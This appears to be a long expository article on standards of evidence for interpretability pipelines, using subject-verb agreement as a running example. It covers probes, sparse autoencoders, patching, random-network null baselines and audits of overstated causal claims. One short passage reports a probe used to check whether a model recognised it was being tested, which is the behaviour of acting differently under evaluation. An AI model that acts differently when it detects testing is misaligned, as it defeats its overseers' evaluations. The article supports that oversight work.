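# Standards of evidence for interpretability studies that combine several methods, and for reporting their negative results

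## What an interpretability pipeline is and what it tries to show

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network while it turns an input into an output. The networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learn from very large amounts of text. Their developers choose how to train them but do not write the rules they learn. Researchers can record every number computed by a network whose weights are public, but it is hard to work out what those numbers mean.

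Each interpretability method gives only partial evidence, so many studies combine several. An *interpretability pipeline* is a set of two or more methods that researchers use in sequence, or side by side, to support one conclusion about a model. The conclusion may be as modest as "this model keeps track of grammatical number" or as serious as "this model can tell when somebody is testing it". How far the evidence supports the conclusion depends on what each method can show by itself and on how the results fit together.

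### The inside of a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and revises the vectors in a series of steps called layers. Pythia-1B, a small open model that researchers often study, has 16 layers, and each vector that passes between them holds 2,048 numbers. *Activations* are the numbers that a network computes at some internal point while it processes an input. They vary with the input, whereas the network's weights stay fixed after training.

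Most current language models are transformers, and a layer of a transformer has two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, so that a verb late in a sentence can depend on a noun near its start. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, work on each position separately, and their single units are what researchers usually mean by neurons. Both kinds of component add their results to the vector. Leaving aside some rescaling, the vector h after layer n is

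h(n) = h(n−1) + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP.

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that the addition lets researchers split a model's computation into contributions from single components. They can therefore remove or replace one contribution and let the rest of the network run as before.

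Most neurons don't stand for a single thing. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, cite a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both lipstick and wild boars. Researchers have therefore turned to *directions*. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each number in the activation vector. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the products gives how strongly the activation points in that direction. A direction can pick out a pattern spread over hundreds of neurons, none of which means much alone.

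### One claim and five methods

Suppose a researcher claims that a language model tracks whether the subject of a sentence is plural and uses this information to choose the verb. After "The lamps beside the door", for example, the right verb is "are", although the nearest noun, "door", is singular. The claim has two parts, that the model tracks this information and that it uses it, and each needs its own evidence.

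Subject-verb agreement has served as a test case for years. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, studied it in recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, and spelled out what it demands: a model must detect the number of the subject, store it while other words go by, and work out which noun belongs to which verb. The task is also easy to score. The researcher compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" and takes the logarithm of their ratio. Say the score is +3 after "The lamps beside the door", which makes "are" about twenty times as likely as "is", and −3 after "The lamp beside the door". (These numbers, like the sentences, are made up.)

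A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from activations. Here the researcher would collect the activations at the word "door" from a few thousand sentences, label each sentence's subject as singular or plural, and fit a direction that separates the two groups. If the probe then sorts new sentences correctly, the activations at "door" contain information about the subject's number, which is evidence that the model tracks it. This doesn't show whether the model uses the information, since, as Barez and colleagues note, activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

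A researcher using a *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, doesn't have to name the property beforehand. An SAE is a second network that learns a large dictionary of items, called *features*, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Solinsky and Pakhomov's dictionaries have 32 times as many features as the activation has numbers, and for each activation the SAE keeps only the strongest few and sets the rest to zero. The researcher would look for features that become active on "lamps" but not on "lamp", read other text where the same feature is active, and perhaps label it "plural subject". That feature is a candidate for the part of the model that might do the tracking. The label is the researcher's summary of the examples, and it can suggest that the feature does more than it actually does. In the small model Pythia-70M, Solinsky and Pakhomov found more features that marked plural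 nouns than features that changed the verb when altered.

*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes, which gives evidence about whether the model uses the information in that activation. The researcher runs the model on "The lamp beside the door", saves the output of one attention head at the last word, and inserts it at the same place in a run on "The lamps beside the door". If the score drops from +3 to −2, the patch has covered five of the six points that separate the two sentences, or 83%, and the head's output carries something that the choice of verb depends on. A sensible control is to patch from "The lamps beside the doors", where another noun has changed but the verb should not. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) pairs its prompts this way, changing the subject to get the activations to copy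 in and changing the distracting noun for the control. *Ablation*, a related method, removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average or to its value on another input.

In *steering*, the researcher adds a direction to the activations to change what the model does. One common recipe takes the average activation for sentences with plural subjects, subtracts the average for sentences with singular ones, and adds some multiple of the difference v to the activation:

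new h = h + αv,

where α sets the strength and the sign of the push. If a negative α makes the model write "The lamps beside the door is", then this direction can control the verb. A hard enough push can also disturb a great deal else, so the size of the push matters. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), which studies agreement in six models from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, handles this during free text generation by stepping in only where "is", "are", "was" and "were" together have enough probability, and then by pushing only as hard as it takes to flip the verb.

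A *verbaliser* is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. The researcher would give it the activation from the word "door", without the sentence, and ask whether the subject is singular or plural. The answer "plural" would support the claim that the original model tracks number, much as the probe does, and a more open question could bring up something nobody had thought to train a probe for. But a verbaliser can also reconstruct the sentence from the activation and work out the answer from that, in which case its answer is not evidence of a separate record of number. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found such shortcuts to be severe and widespread.

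### Methods in series and methods in parallel

No single one of these results would establish the whole claim about the lamps, and there are two ways of putting them together.

In a *series* pipeline, one method picks the object that the next one tests. For example, researchers might use an SAE to find a candidate feature for plural subjects, then ablate that feature to see whether the verb changes. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, give an example with real sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet". Pythia-1B has about 131,000 MLP neurons (8,192 in each of 16 layers), and testing them and their combinations one after another would be slow. So Yao and colleagues first estimated a score for each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the preference for the right verb would change if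 the activation changed slightly. They treat this score only as a source of hypotheses.

They then tested the top-ranked neurons by replacing their activations in two ways. They used averages to see whether the preference for the right verb weakened, and activations from the twin sentence to see whether the preference shifted to the other verb. In the fully trained model, 18 neurons and one attention head captured the main channel for agreement. A subset of components and connections that carries out one behaviour like this is called a *circuit*. They chose the candidates on 400 sentence pairs and measured the effects on a separate 192. This separation matters because components chosen for scoring well on one set of sentences will tend to score well on that set again.

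Other studies of agreement have also read a model's activations first and then changed them. Lasri and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, first confirmed that the activations of BERT, an older language model, encode number. They then erased that information at different layers and measured the effect on agreement. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, manipulated a linear encoding of number in the same model. BERT's verbs were 91% correct before the intervention and up to 85% incorrect after it. This is a stronger result than a mere loss of accuracy, because an intervention that only damaged the model should have moved accuracy towards 50% rather than switching most verbs to the wrong form.

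The weakness of a series is that later steps depend on choices made in earlier ones. If the SAE has no feature for plural subjects, the ablation will miss the right target, and the lack of an effect will be better evidence about the SAE's dictionary than about the model. A successful ablation is evidence that the feature identified by the SAE plays a role, but other parts of the model may play the same role.

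In a *parallel* pipeline, researchers apply several methods to the same question without letting one choose the target for another. For the lamps, they might train a probe on the activation at "door", give the same activation to a verbaliser, and separately patch every attention head in the model. If the probe and the verbaliser both return "plural", their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both read the same activation and could be responding to a trace of the word "lamps" itself. Agreement between the probe and the patching would add more, since the probe reads activations and patching changes them. If the probe succeeds but patching at "door" has no effect, the two results are compatible, because the grammatical number may be present there but unused, or a second route through the network may supply it when the first one changes.

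Many studies mix the two arrangements, running several methods in series within one branch of a parallel comparison. The reader then has to work out which results depend on which, because three methods in a series that all start from one SAE feature do not provide three independent pieces of evidence.

### Why standards became an issue

When methods are combined loosely, researchers can accept a plausible explanation without testing it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey and colleagues (2025) describe the work as three steps: take the network apart, describe what the parts do, and validate the descriptions. They complain that researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions. Where validation is weak, the interpretation of a result depends on the researcher's judgement. Someone who has read twenty examples may label a feature "plural subject", while a colleague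 who has read the same examples might label it "household objects in groups". Sharkey and colleagues list as an open problem how to validate explanations in ways "that do not depend on researcher intuition".

More experiments of the usual kind do not automatically close the gap. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) sets out what the figures that papers normally report leave untested. A patching effect can pass through a parallel or normally dormant pathway, so it does not prove that the model relies on the proposed route alone. If steering a feature changes the model's behaviour, that shows the feature matters causally, but not that it is one of the basic units in which the model works. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) proposes a more direct check, asking how likely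 the method would be to reveal the absence of the supposed mechanism if it were absent.

Researchers also lack a shared measure of success. In their survey, Barez and colleagues point out that researchers judge SAEs by how accurately and sparsely they reconstruct activations, circuits by how much of a behaviour they recover, and steering by how far the behaviour moves, even though all three are used to control a model's output. Three papers could each report success on the plural subject without giving readers a way to compare the results. The survey also finds that researchers often rely on hand-picked examples and skip simple baselines, and may leave out negative results. Leaving out negative results is especially harmful for pipelines, because readers can't tell how many combinations failed before one worked.

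A mistaken finding about grammar does little harm, but developers now also cite internal evidence when they assess their own models, where a mistake matters far more. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic used a probe to check whether its model Mythos recognised that it was in a test. The probe indicated recognition 8 to 17% of the time, and Anthropic then suppressed the concept to see what would change. This is a series pipeline of the same form as the one for the lamps.

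Both cases raise four questions. What tests must each method pass before its result counts as evidence? What does a result for one behaviour in one model establish about other behaviours and other models? When does combining methods justify more confidence than the best single method? And when a test finds nothing, is the mechanism missing, or was the test too weak to detect it?

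## What published papers claim and what they tested

The claim about the lamps had two parts, that a model tracks grammatical number and that the model uses this information. Published papers make claims of at least four strengths, and the wording often leaves the intended strength unclear. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such claims with a ladder of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one without further assumptions.

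### Four claims about the lamps

The weakest claim is that a researcher can read a property from the activations, as the probe at "door" reads the subject's number. This is an association, because the researcher has only observed the model without intervening on it. Joshi and colleagues would let the researcher call number "decodable" at this layer, but not say that the model "represents" it there.

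The claim that changing a component changes behaviour on average is stronger. Suppose a researcher takes 100 plural sentences, replaces the activation at "door" with the one from the singular version of each sentence, and sees the average score fall from +3 to −1 (made-up numbers). This intervention supports a claim about this replacement, this score and sentences like these. We can infer little from it about any one sentence, because the average would be the same whether every score fell by four points or half of them fell by eight and the rest didn't change. The BERT result described earlier, in which most verbs switched to the wrong form, is also about a set of sentences. Hao and Linzen add that other things might affect the verb in more natural text, such as which words usually go together or what the surrounding discourse is about.

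An even stronger claim is that the output for this particular input would have differed. For example, after "The lamps beside the door", the model would have preferred "is" if the activation at "door" had been different. Pearl evaluates such counterfactuals by inferring the background conditions of the case, making the change, and working out the result with those conditions held fixed. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the network as a deterministic causal model, in which a fixed input and a fixed intervention always give the same output. A researcher can therefore run the sentence about the lamps with and without the change and compare the outputs. Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims about language models "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". That seems too strong for a neural network, although it would be right for a patient, who can't both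 take a drug and not take it.

Deciding which change to make is harder, because setting the activation to zero, to an average, or to its value on the singular sentence answers three different questions. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) computes its counterfactuals by changing the input and running the unchanged network on it, which avoids activations that no input would produce. But changing "lamps" to "lamp" alters many other activations along with the one at "door". *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) uses "counterfactual" more broadly, for any activation that a component would not naturally take on the given input, which covers ordinary ablation and patching. A paper with "counterfactual" evidence in this sense may have measured only an average effect.

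The strongest claim is that a component is the mechanism the unmodified model uses. To support it, a researcher needs evidence from the higher rungs of Pearl's ladder and must also rule out the parallel or normally idle routes through which a patching effect can pass. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) similarly argues that researchers should not assign an attention head a meaningful role (say, "subject-number head") without matched interventional tests of that role, even if the head matters to the behaviour, carries information that a probe can read, and has an ablation effect that can be reversed.

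### An audit of wording

Joshi and colleagues measured how often papers word their claims more strongly than their methods allow. They took 186 claims from 50 papers that appeared between 2021 and 2026 at major conferences and workshops, in a journal, or as preprints. They chose the papers to cover the main types of method rather than at random. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, extracted the claims under human oversight and scored each one from 1 to 3 twice, once for the rung that the method reaches and once for the rung that the wording implies. Patching reported as finding "the circuit" has a gap of one rung, and a probe result reported with the verb "encodes" has a gap of two. The codebook's examples of top-rung wording include "The model encodes subject-verb agreement in this subspace".

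Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%) had a gap, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. The gap was one rung in 76 of them and two rungs in 23. Circuit-discovery papers had the highest average rate, at 64%, and applied papers the lowest, at 35%. The rate was 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere, so a shortage of space in abstracts doesn't explain the pattern.

These figures measure how a reader could interpret a sentence, and they depend heavily on the coding rules. The coders ignored hedges, so they scored "may encode" as "encodes". "The circuit" may simply mean the circuit that the researchers found. When Joshi and colleagues dropped the 12 gaps that rested only on such conventions, the share fell to 47.0%. The verb "encodes" is a bigger problem because they classify it inconsistently in their appendix. They put it on the top rung in the codebook, but their checklist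 for authors lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, which a probe can support. They give "encodes" after a probe as the typical two-rung gap. If all 23 of those gaps were removed, the share would be 41%.

The coders also disagreed with one another. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, scored all the claims from identical instructions. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.66 for the method's rung and 0.56 for the wording's. Joshi and colleagues had set 0.6 in advance as the threshold for substantial agreement. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model. Opus 4.5 found a gap in 42% of claims when it worked from a fixed prompt, against 53.5% in the original supervised session. Joshi and colleagues checked 43 claims against the source papers and corrected 16% of them, mostly because the claim's location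 in the paper was recorded wrongly. They also warn that models trained on the same literature may agree for that reason alone.

"About half" is therefore a fair summary of one coding, but the coders disagreed enough that the share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. A gap between a paper's claims and its methods also doesn't mean that its findings are wrong. One of the papers that Joshi and colleagues used to calibrate the coding made much stronger claims than its methods supported, yet several groups had independently replicated its findings.

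### An audit of assumptions

Even a paper with carefully chosen verbs may not explain why its evidence points to one mechanism and not another. Lin and Liu (2026) raise this concern in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the evidence to establish the causal claim. In a patching study, one such assumption is that the patch did not act through an idle route.

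Lin and Liu first audited ten papers, chosen to span several methods and coded by one person. None had a section stating its identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. None included a test that could have proved an assumption false, but three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Five offered a validation score, such as a circuit's faithfulness or the effect of an ablation, as support for a causal claim without explaining the connection. Another three did this with caveats. The other two kept validation and identification separate, and both were critiques of existing methods.

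Two coders then read 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. They judged that 19 or 26 of the papers, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements, gave a validation score in place of an argument about identification. Under the stricter rule, all six sparse autoencoder papers did this, compared with two of the seven activation patching papers. Lin and Liu attribute the difference to earlier work on how patching can mislead. The coders' agreement on this question was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43 (on a scale similar to alpha's). Their kappa on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was 0.26.

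Lin and Liu regard the count of 0 in 30 as their firmest result, but it adds little to the 0 in 10. The coders of the 30 papers saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue, and abstracts rarely show whether the main text has an assumptions section. The sample of ten is also very small. Even if it had been random, as many as a quarter of all papers could have such a section and none appear in the sample. Lin and Liu say that the audit can't estimate how common the problem is. They attribute the coders' disagreement about what counts as disclosure to papers stating their assumptions unclearly, but an unclear coding rule could equally explain it.

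*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) compares papers with their code to check whether the experiments exist as described, which neither audit does. It reports one repository that lacked the code for two published experiments.

### Disclosing the assumptions

Lin and Liu take their remedy from econometrics, where a paper that claims a causal effect states early which assumptions make it possible to infer that effect from the data. Their norm has five steps, applied here to a patching study that reports a circuit for subject-verb agreement.

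1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association. "These neurons drive the choice of verb" is causal.
2. If it is causal, name the identification strategy, meaning the kind of argument that leads from the data to the cause. Here it is patching between sentences that differ only in the number of the subject.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section of the main text, and say why each is plausible and what evidence there is for it. The circuit contains every route by which number reaches the verb. Patching doesn't activate an idle route. The score for "are" against "is" captures agreement.
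4. For each core assumption, run a test that could refute it, show how the conclusion would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it. If the model still chooses the right verb after the researcher ablates the whole circuit, for example, the circuit doesn't contain every route.
5. Discuss what remains of the conclusion if an assumption fails. With a second route, "the agreement circuit" becomes "one circuit that contributes to agreement".

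The three assumptions follow Lin and Liu's worked example, a well-known circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to identify who receives something in a sentence about two people.

Some researchers regard interpretability as engineering and may see no need to disclose their assumptions. Lin and Liu answer that the disclosure norm applies only to papers that use causal language. They accept that authors could comply with boilerplate, and they want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions from perfunctory ones. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) uses a language model for part of that review, to search a written account of a circuit for evidence on each checklist item. But even when authors state plainly that they assume a circuit is complete, the assumption may remain untested, because nobody can list every route through a large network.

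Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, propose judging a claim by whether others could refute it if it were wrong, get the same result when they repeat the work, and use it to predict behaviour that nobody has yet tested. They conclude that none of the four families of methods they considered currently meets all three criteria, but this is their own judgement and is not based on a count of papers.

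### Stating the question

Assumptions are easier to judge once the question is precise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title recalls a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, defines an interpretability task by three choices: a distribution of questions about the network, a set of admissible explanations, and a measure of error. With these fixed, every admissible explanation e has a risk:

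L(e) = E[D(q(C), S_e(q))]

C is the network together with the inputs under study, and q is a question drawn from the distribution. q(C) is the network's true answer, and S_e(q) is the answer that follows from the explanation. D measures how far apart the two answers are, and E averages over questions. The risk is therefore the explanation's average error on the questions the researcher chose to ask.

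For the probe, each question is whether the subject is singular or plural, given the activation at "door". The admissible explanations are linear classifiers, and the error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A probe that gets 80 of 1,000 new sentences wrong has an estimated risk of 0.08, equivalent to 92% accuracy. None of the questions involves changing the network, so even a risk of zero would show only that the researcher can read the subject's number from the activations.

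For the circuit, each question is what probabilities the full model gives to the next word after a sentence. The admissible explanations are subsets of the model's components, and a subset's answer is the model's output when the researcher ablates all other components. The error is usually the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. If the full model gives "are" a probability of 90% and "is" 10%, and the circuit alone gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.037. The circuit's risk is the average error over many sentences. A low risk shows that the circuit can reproduce the behaviour under this kind of ablation, although a different circuit may do equally well.

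The circuit's error (0.037) is lower than the probe's (0.08), but this doesn't make the circuit the better explanation, because the two errors are on different questions. The formula also helps separate four problems. The estimate may be noisy because the researcher used too few sentences. Even the best admissible explanation may have a high risk, for example if the model stored grammatical number in a form that no linear classifier could read. Several explanations may tie for the lowest risk. And the risk may measure something other than what the paper claims, as when authors offer a probe's accuracy as proof that the model uses grammatical number to choose its verb.

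Researchers using the formula still choose which questions to ask, and an author could consider only a short list of explanations on which a favourite is sure to win. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* allows this but requires the author to report the restriction, so that readers can treat it as an assumption. Authors needn't write out the notation as long as they could state the three choices if asked. The paper also exempts exploratory work, so a researcher may browse a dictionary of features for one that looks like "plural subject" without first defining a task, but must define one when testing whether that label is right.

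## Running the analysis where there is nothing to find

Even a well-defined test can give a good score for the wrong reason. To check for this, a researcher can run the same analysis on a *null baseline*, which is something that can't contain the claimed mechanism, such as a network with random weights. If the score is as good there as on the real model, it isn't evidence of the mechanism.

In the best-known example, from 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts, the standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations in the photographs. The analysis tested thousands of spots without correcting for the number of tests.

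### A random BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on a version of BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. The experiment takes 300 sentences from film reviews, averages the activations over each sentence at every layer, and splits the averages into principal components (the directions along which they vary most). It then tests whether each component correlates with the sentence's sentiment. Some of the correlations are statistically significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A simple probe trained on the same network also classifies the sentences by sentiment better than chance.

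The correlations have the same multiple-testing problem as the salmon study. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if no real relation exists, so about one in twenty tests on pure noise will pass at 0.05. For example, testing 20 components in each of 12 hypothetical layers would take 240 tests and produce about 12 false findings on pure noise. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0002. According to the paper, its correlations probably wouldn't survive such a correction.

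The probe's accuracy is harder to dismiss, because there are only a few layers to correct for and the accuracy can have a real cause. A random BERT gives each word a meaningless vector, but always the same one, so "dreadful" shifts the sentence average in much the same way each time. A probe can learn that shift from labelled sentences. The activations therefore contain information about sentiment, even though the network has learned nothing about it. To show that training gave BERT this information, a researcher has to compare the accuracy of a probe on the trained network with that of probes on random networks, rather than with chance accuracy.

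The paper does this for three properties, with 100 random networks each. For sentiment, now with 1,000 sentences, trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test couldn't distinguish any layer from the random versions. The gap grew in later layers, so a larger sample might have revealed a difference. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the random versions.

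The third property was the location of places, which the probe had to predict from Pythia-160M's representations of their names. Here the random networks kept the trained word vectors. Those vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The last trained layers clearly did better than the random ones, so training the layers had added something to what was already in the word vectors.

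### From heat maps to sparse autoencoders

Researchers were randomising weights before SAEs became popular. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's answer. Some maps still looked plausible after the team randomised the classifier's weights. Other researchers soon reported that probes could reach high accuracy on random representations.

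Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the test to SAEs. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and made random versions in three ways:

- They redrew all the weights from a normal distribution, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix.
- They did the same but kept the trained word vectors.
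- They used the weights that Pythia's developers had saved before training began.

As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector for each occurrence of a word, so that no word had a consistent representation. They then trained SAEs on each version and sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote a label for each feature, then read texts with certain words marked and used the label to judge whether the marked words were the ones that activated the feature.

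In the largest model, these label scores overlapped for the trained and random networks, while the control scored close to chance. Measures of how well the SAE reconstructed the activations were often similar too. The label scores separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models, which fits an earlier Anthropic study where such scores worked well on a one-layer model.

Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated the trained models from the random ones, which was how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Features in the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while those in the random models mostly stayed tied to one token or a few.

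This supports a common reply to the paper. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argues that the scores are similar because random networks still yield single-token features, which are the easiest to label. The commenter saw three of the random network's features in the paper's appendix, and all three were single-token features. The thread also quotes Anthropic's 2023 check, which found many single-token features in a random one-layer model but found that the rest made little sense. Another commenter blames the similar scores on how researchers evaluate SAEs and would bet that features from trained models are much better.

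Heap and colleagues largely agree. They claim only that a high average label score doesn't show that SAEs have learned something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them. The paper's original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but the version they published at the ICLR conference in 2026 has the metrics in its title instead.

### What a random network inherits

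A deeper objection is that a random network does contain something to find, because it inherits structure from its input. Heap and colleagues show how this could work. Suppose each input x combines a few active items from a long list. Write this as x = Dz, where z records which items are active and how strongly, and D holds one direction for each item. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces

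Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but z hasn't, so the output still combines the same few items. An SAE that finds them has described the activations correctly.

Real layers aren't purely linear, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through small random networks. The outputs were easier to rebuild from a few features even when the inputs were pure noise. Random networks may therefore create this kind of structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues don't settle which effect matters more in transformers.

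I think the objection is correct, but it narrows what the SAE evidence can support. A feature labelled "the word lamps" might score well in either a trained or a random network, so it tells us little about what the model learned. The label "plural subject" is a stronger claim, because a feature that fits it should respond to "lamps" when it is the subject but not when it is a distracting noun. Testing for that difference would be more informative than reporting another average label score.

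### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. They began with artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. Some directions were far more common than others, as in real models. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

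The rarest directions appeared only about three times in a million samples, so it isn't surprising that the SAEs missed them. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but a design called BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200, which rarity can't explain. BatchTopK still explained about 67% of the variance, so an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well even when almost all of its features are wrong.

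An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder contains the feature's direction. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at random values, or with a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions could move only slightly from their random starting points. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Probing measures how well a single feature predicts a concept such as sentiment, where chance is 0.50. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject such as Paris without altering others.

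| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the abstract, the baselines "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for the accuracy of feature labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the probing and editing figures come from different baselines, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. Across two models and three layers, with three training runs each, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, so "come close to" would be fairer than "match". Even so, random dictionaries score too high on these metrics for a high score to show that an SAE has found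 the model's own features.

The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random, because its directions can move during training as long as they keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). A direction can meet this limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a learned one. Tightening the limit to 0.95 cuts that to about 0.3, yet the probing score fell only to 0.64 and the editing score only to 0.68. Partial learning therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the result.

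Korznikov and colleagues consider the objection that SAE features may be meaningful as groups even if single features aren't. They reply that the best baselines trail trained SAEs by only 3 to 8% when a probe uses five features at once. However, that gap is larger than the single-feature gap in five of their six comparisons, which gives the objection some support. They present the work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs. Comparing SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks is a separate test.

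### Testing against twenty random networks

One random network may score unusually high or low, so a researcher needs several. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a Monte Carlo test, which repeats the whole analysis on B null versions and calculates

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as the real score) / (B + 1).

Suppose the probe for plural subjects is 92% accurate on the real model. The researcher makes 20 random versions of the model and trains a new probe on each. If the best of these probes reaches 84%, none matches or beats the real score, and p = (1 + 0)/21, or about 0.048. If one had reached 93%, p would be 2/21, or about 0.095.

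The added 1s count the real model as one of the 21. If training made no difference, the real model would have the same 1 in 21 chance of coming first as any other. Without the 1s, the formula could give a p-value of zero, which no finite number of comparisons can justify.

Twenty null versions are just enough for one test at the 0.05 threshold. If the researcher tests 12 layers separately and applies the Bonferroni correction, the threshold falls to about 0.004, which requires at least 239 null versions. It takes less computation to compare the best of the 12 layers in the real model with the best of the 12 in each null version. This accounts for the choice of layer because the researcher makes the same choice in every null version.

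The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the difference, so a paper should report both. If the random probes average 80%, training accounts for only 12 of the 42 percentage points by which the real probe beats guessing.

Probes need little extra compute, but SAEs can need a lot because each random network needs its own SAE. One of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours to train on a single graphics processor, so training 20 would take about ten days.

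The null versions should go through every step of the pipeline, including the selection of features. Some later steps need another kind of null because they make no sense on a random network. For example, a patching score divides by the difference in the network's output between the singular and plural sentences, which will be almost zero if the network can't choose verbs.

### Choosing a null

Random weights are only one option, and each null tests a different alternative explanation.

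| Null | What it keeps | What the researcher can rule out by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the input text | That these alone produce the result |
| Random layers, trained word vectors | What the model learned about single words | That the word vectors are enough |
| One block of layers reinitialised | The rest of the trained network | That the result doesn't depend on that block |
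| Rotated activations | The lengths of activations and the angles between them | That any other set of axes would do as well |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | That chance or an overly flexible probe explains the score |

A poor choice of null can make the test useless. Rotating the activations is a sensible null for a claim about particular neurons, because it mixes them together. It is useless for an ordinary linear probe that the researcher retrains after the rotation, because the new probe can learn weights that are rotated to match and get the same accuracy. Shuffled labels are too easy to beat for a claim about what the model learned. A probe on a randomly initialized BERT could beat them too, because words like "dreadful" predict sentiment.

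Reinitialising one block has a different weakness. Later layers receive activations unlike those they received in training, so a drop in the score may reflect general damage to the model. Some methods also have their own nulls, such as control tasks for probes and random directions for steering.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network "a low bar". That result can show that training mattered, but not which mechanism the model learned.

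### Thousands of features at once

SAEs make the multiple comparisons problem much worse. The SAE in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) has 32,768 features. If none of them were related to sentiment, about 1,640 would still pass a test at the 0.05 level. With a Bonferroni correction, the Monte Carlo test would need more than 650,000 null networks, and the correction could discard many real features along with the false ones.

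Enkhbayar instead controls the *false discovery rate*, the share of selected features that were selected in error, averaged over many repetitions of the study. The method gives each feature a *knockoff*, a synthetic copy with the same correlations with the other features. The researcher generates the knockoffs without looking at the sentiment labels, so each one shows how useful a feature of that kind can look by luck.

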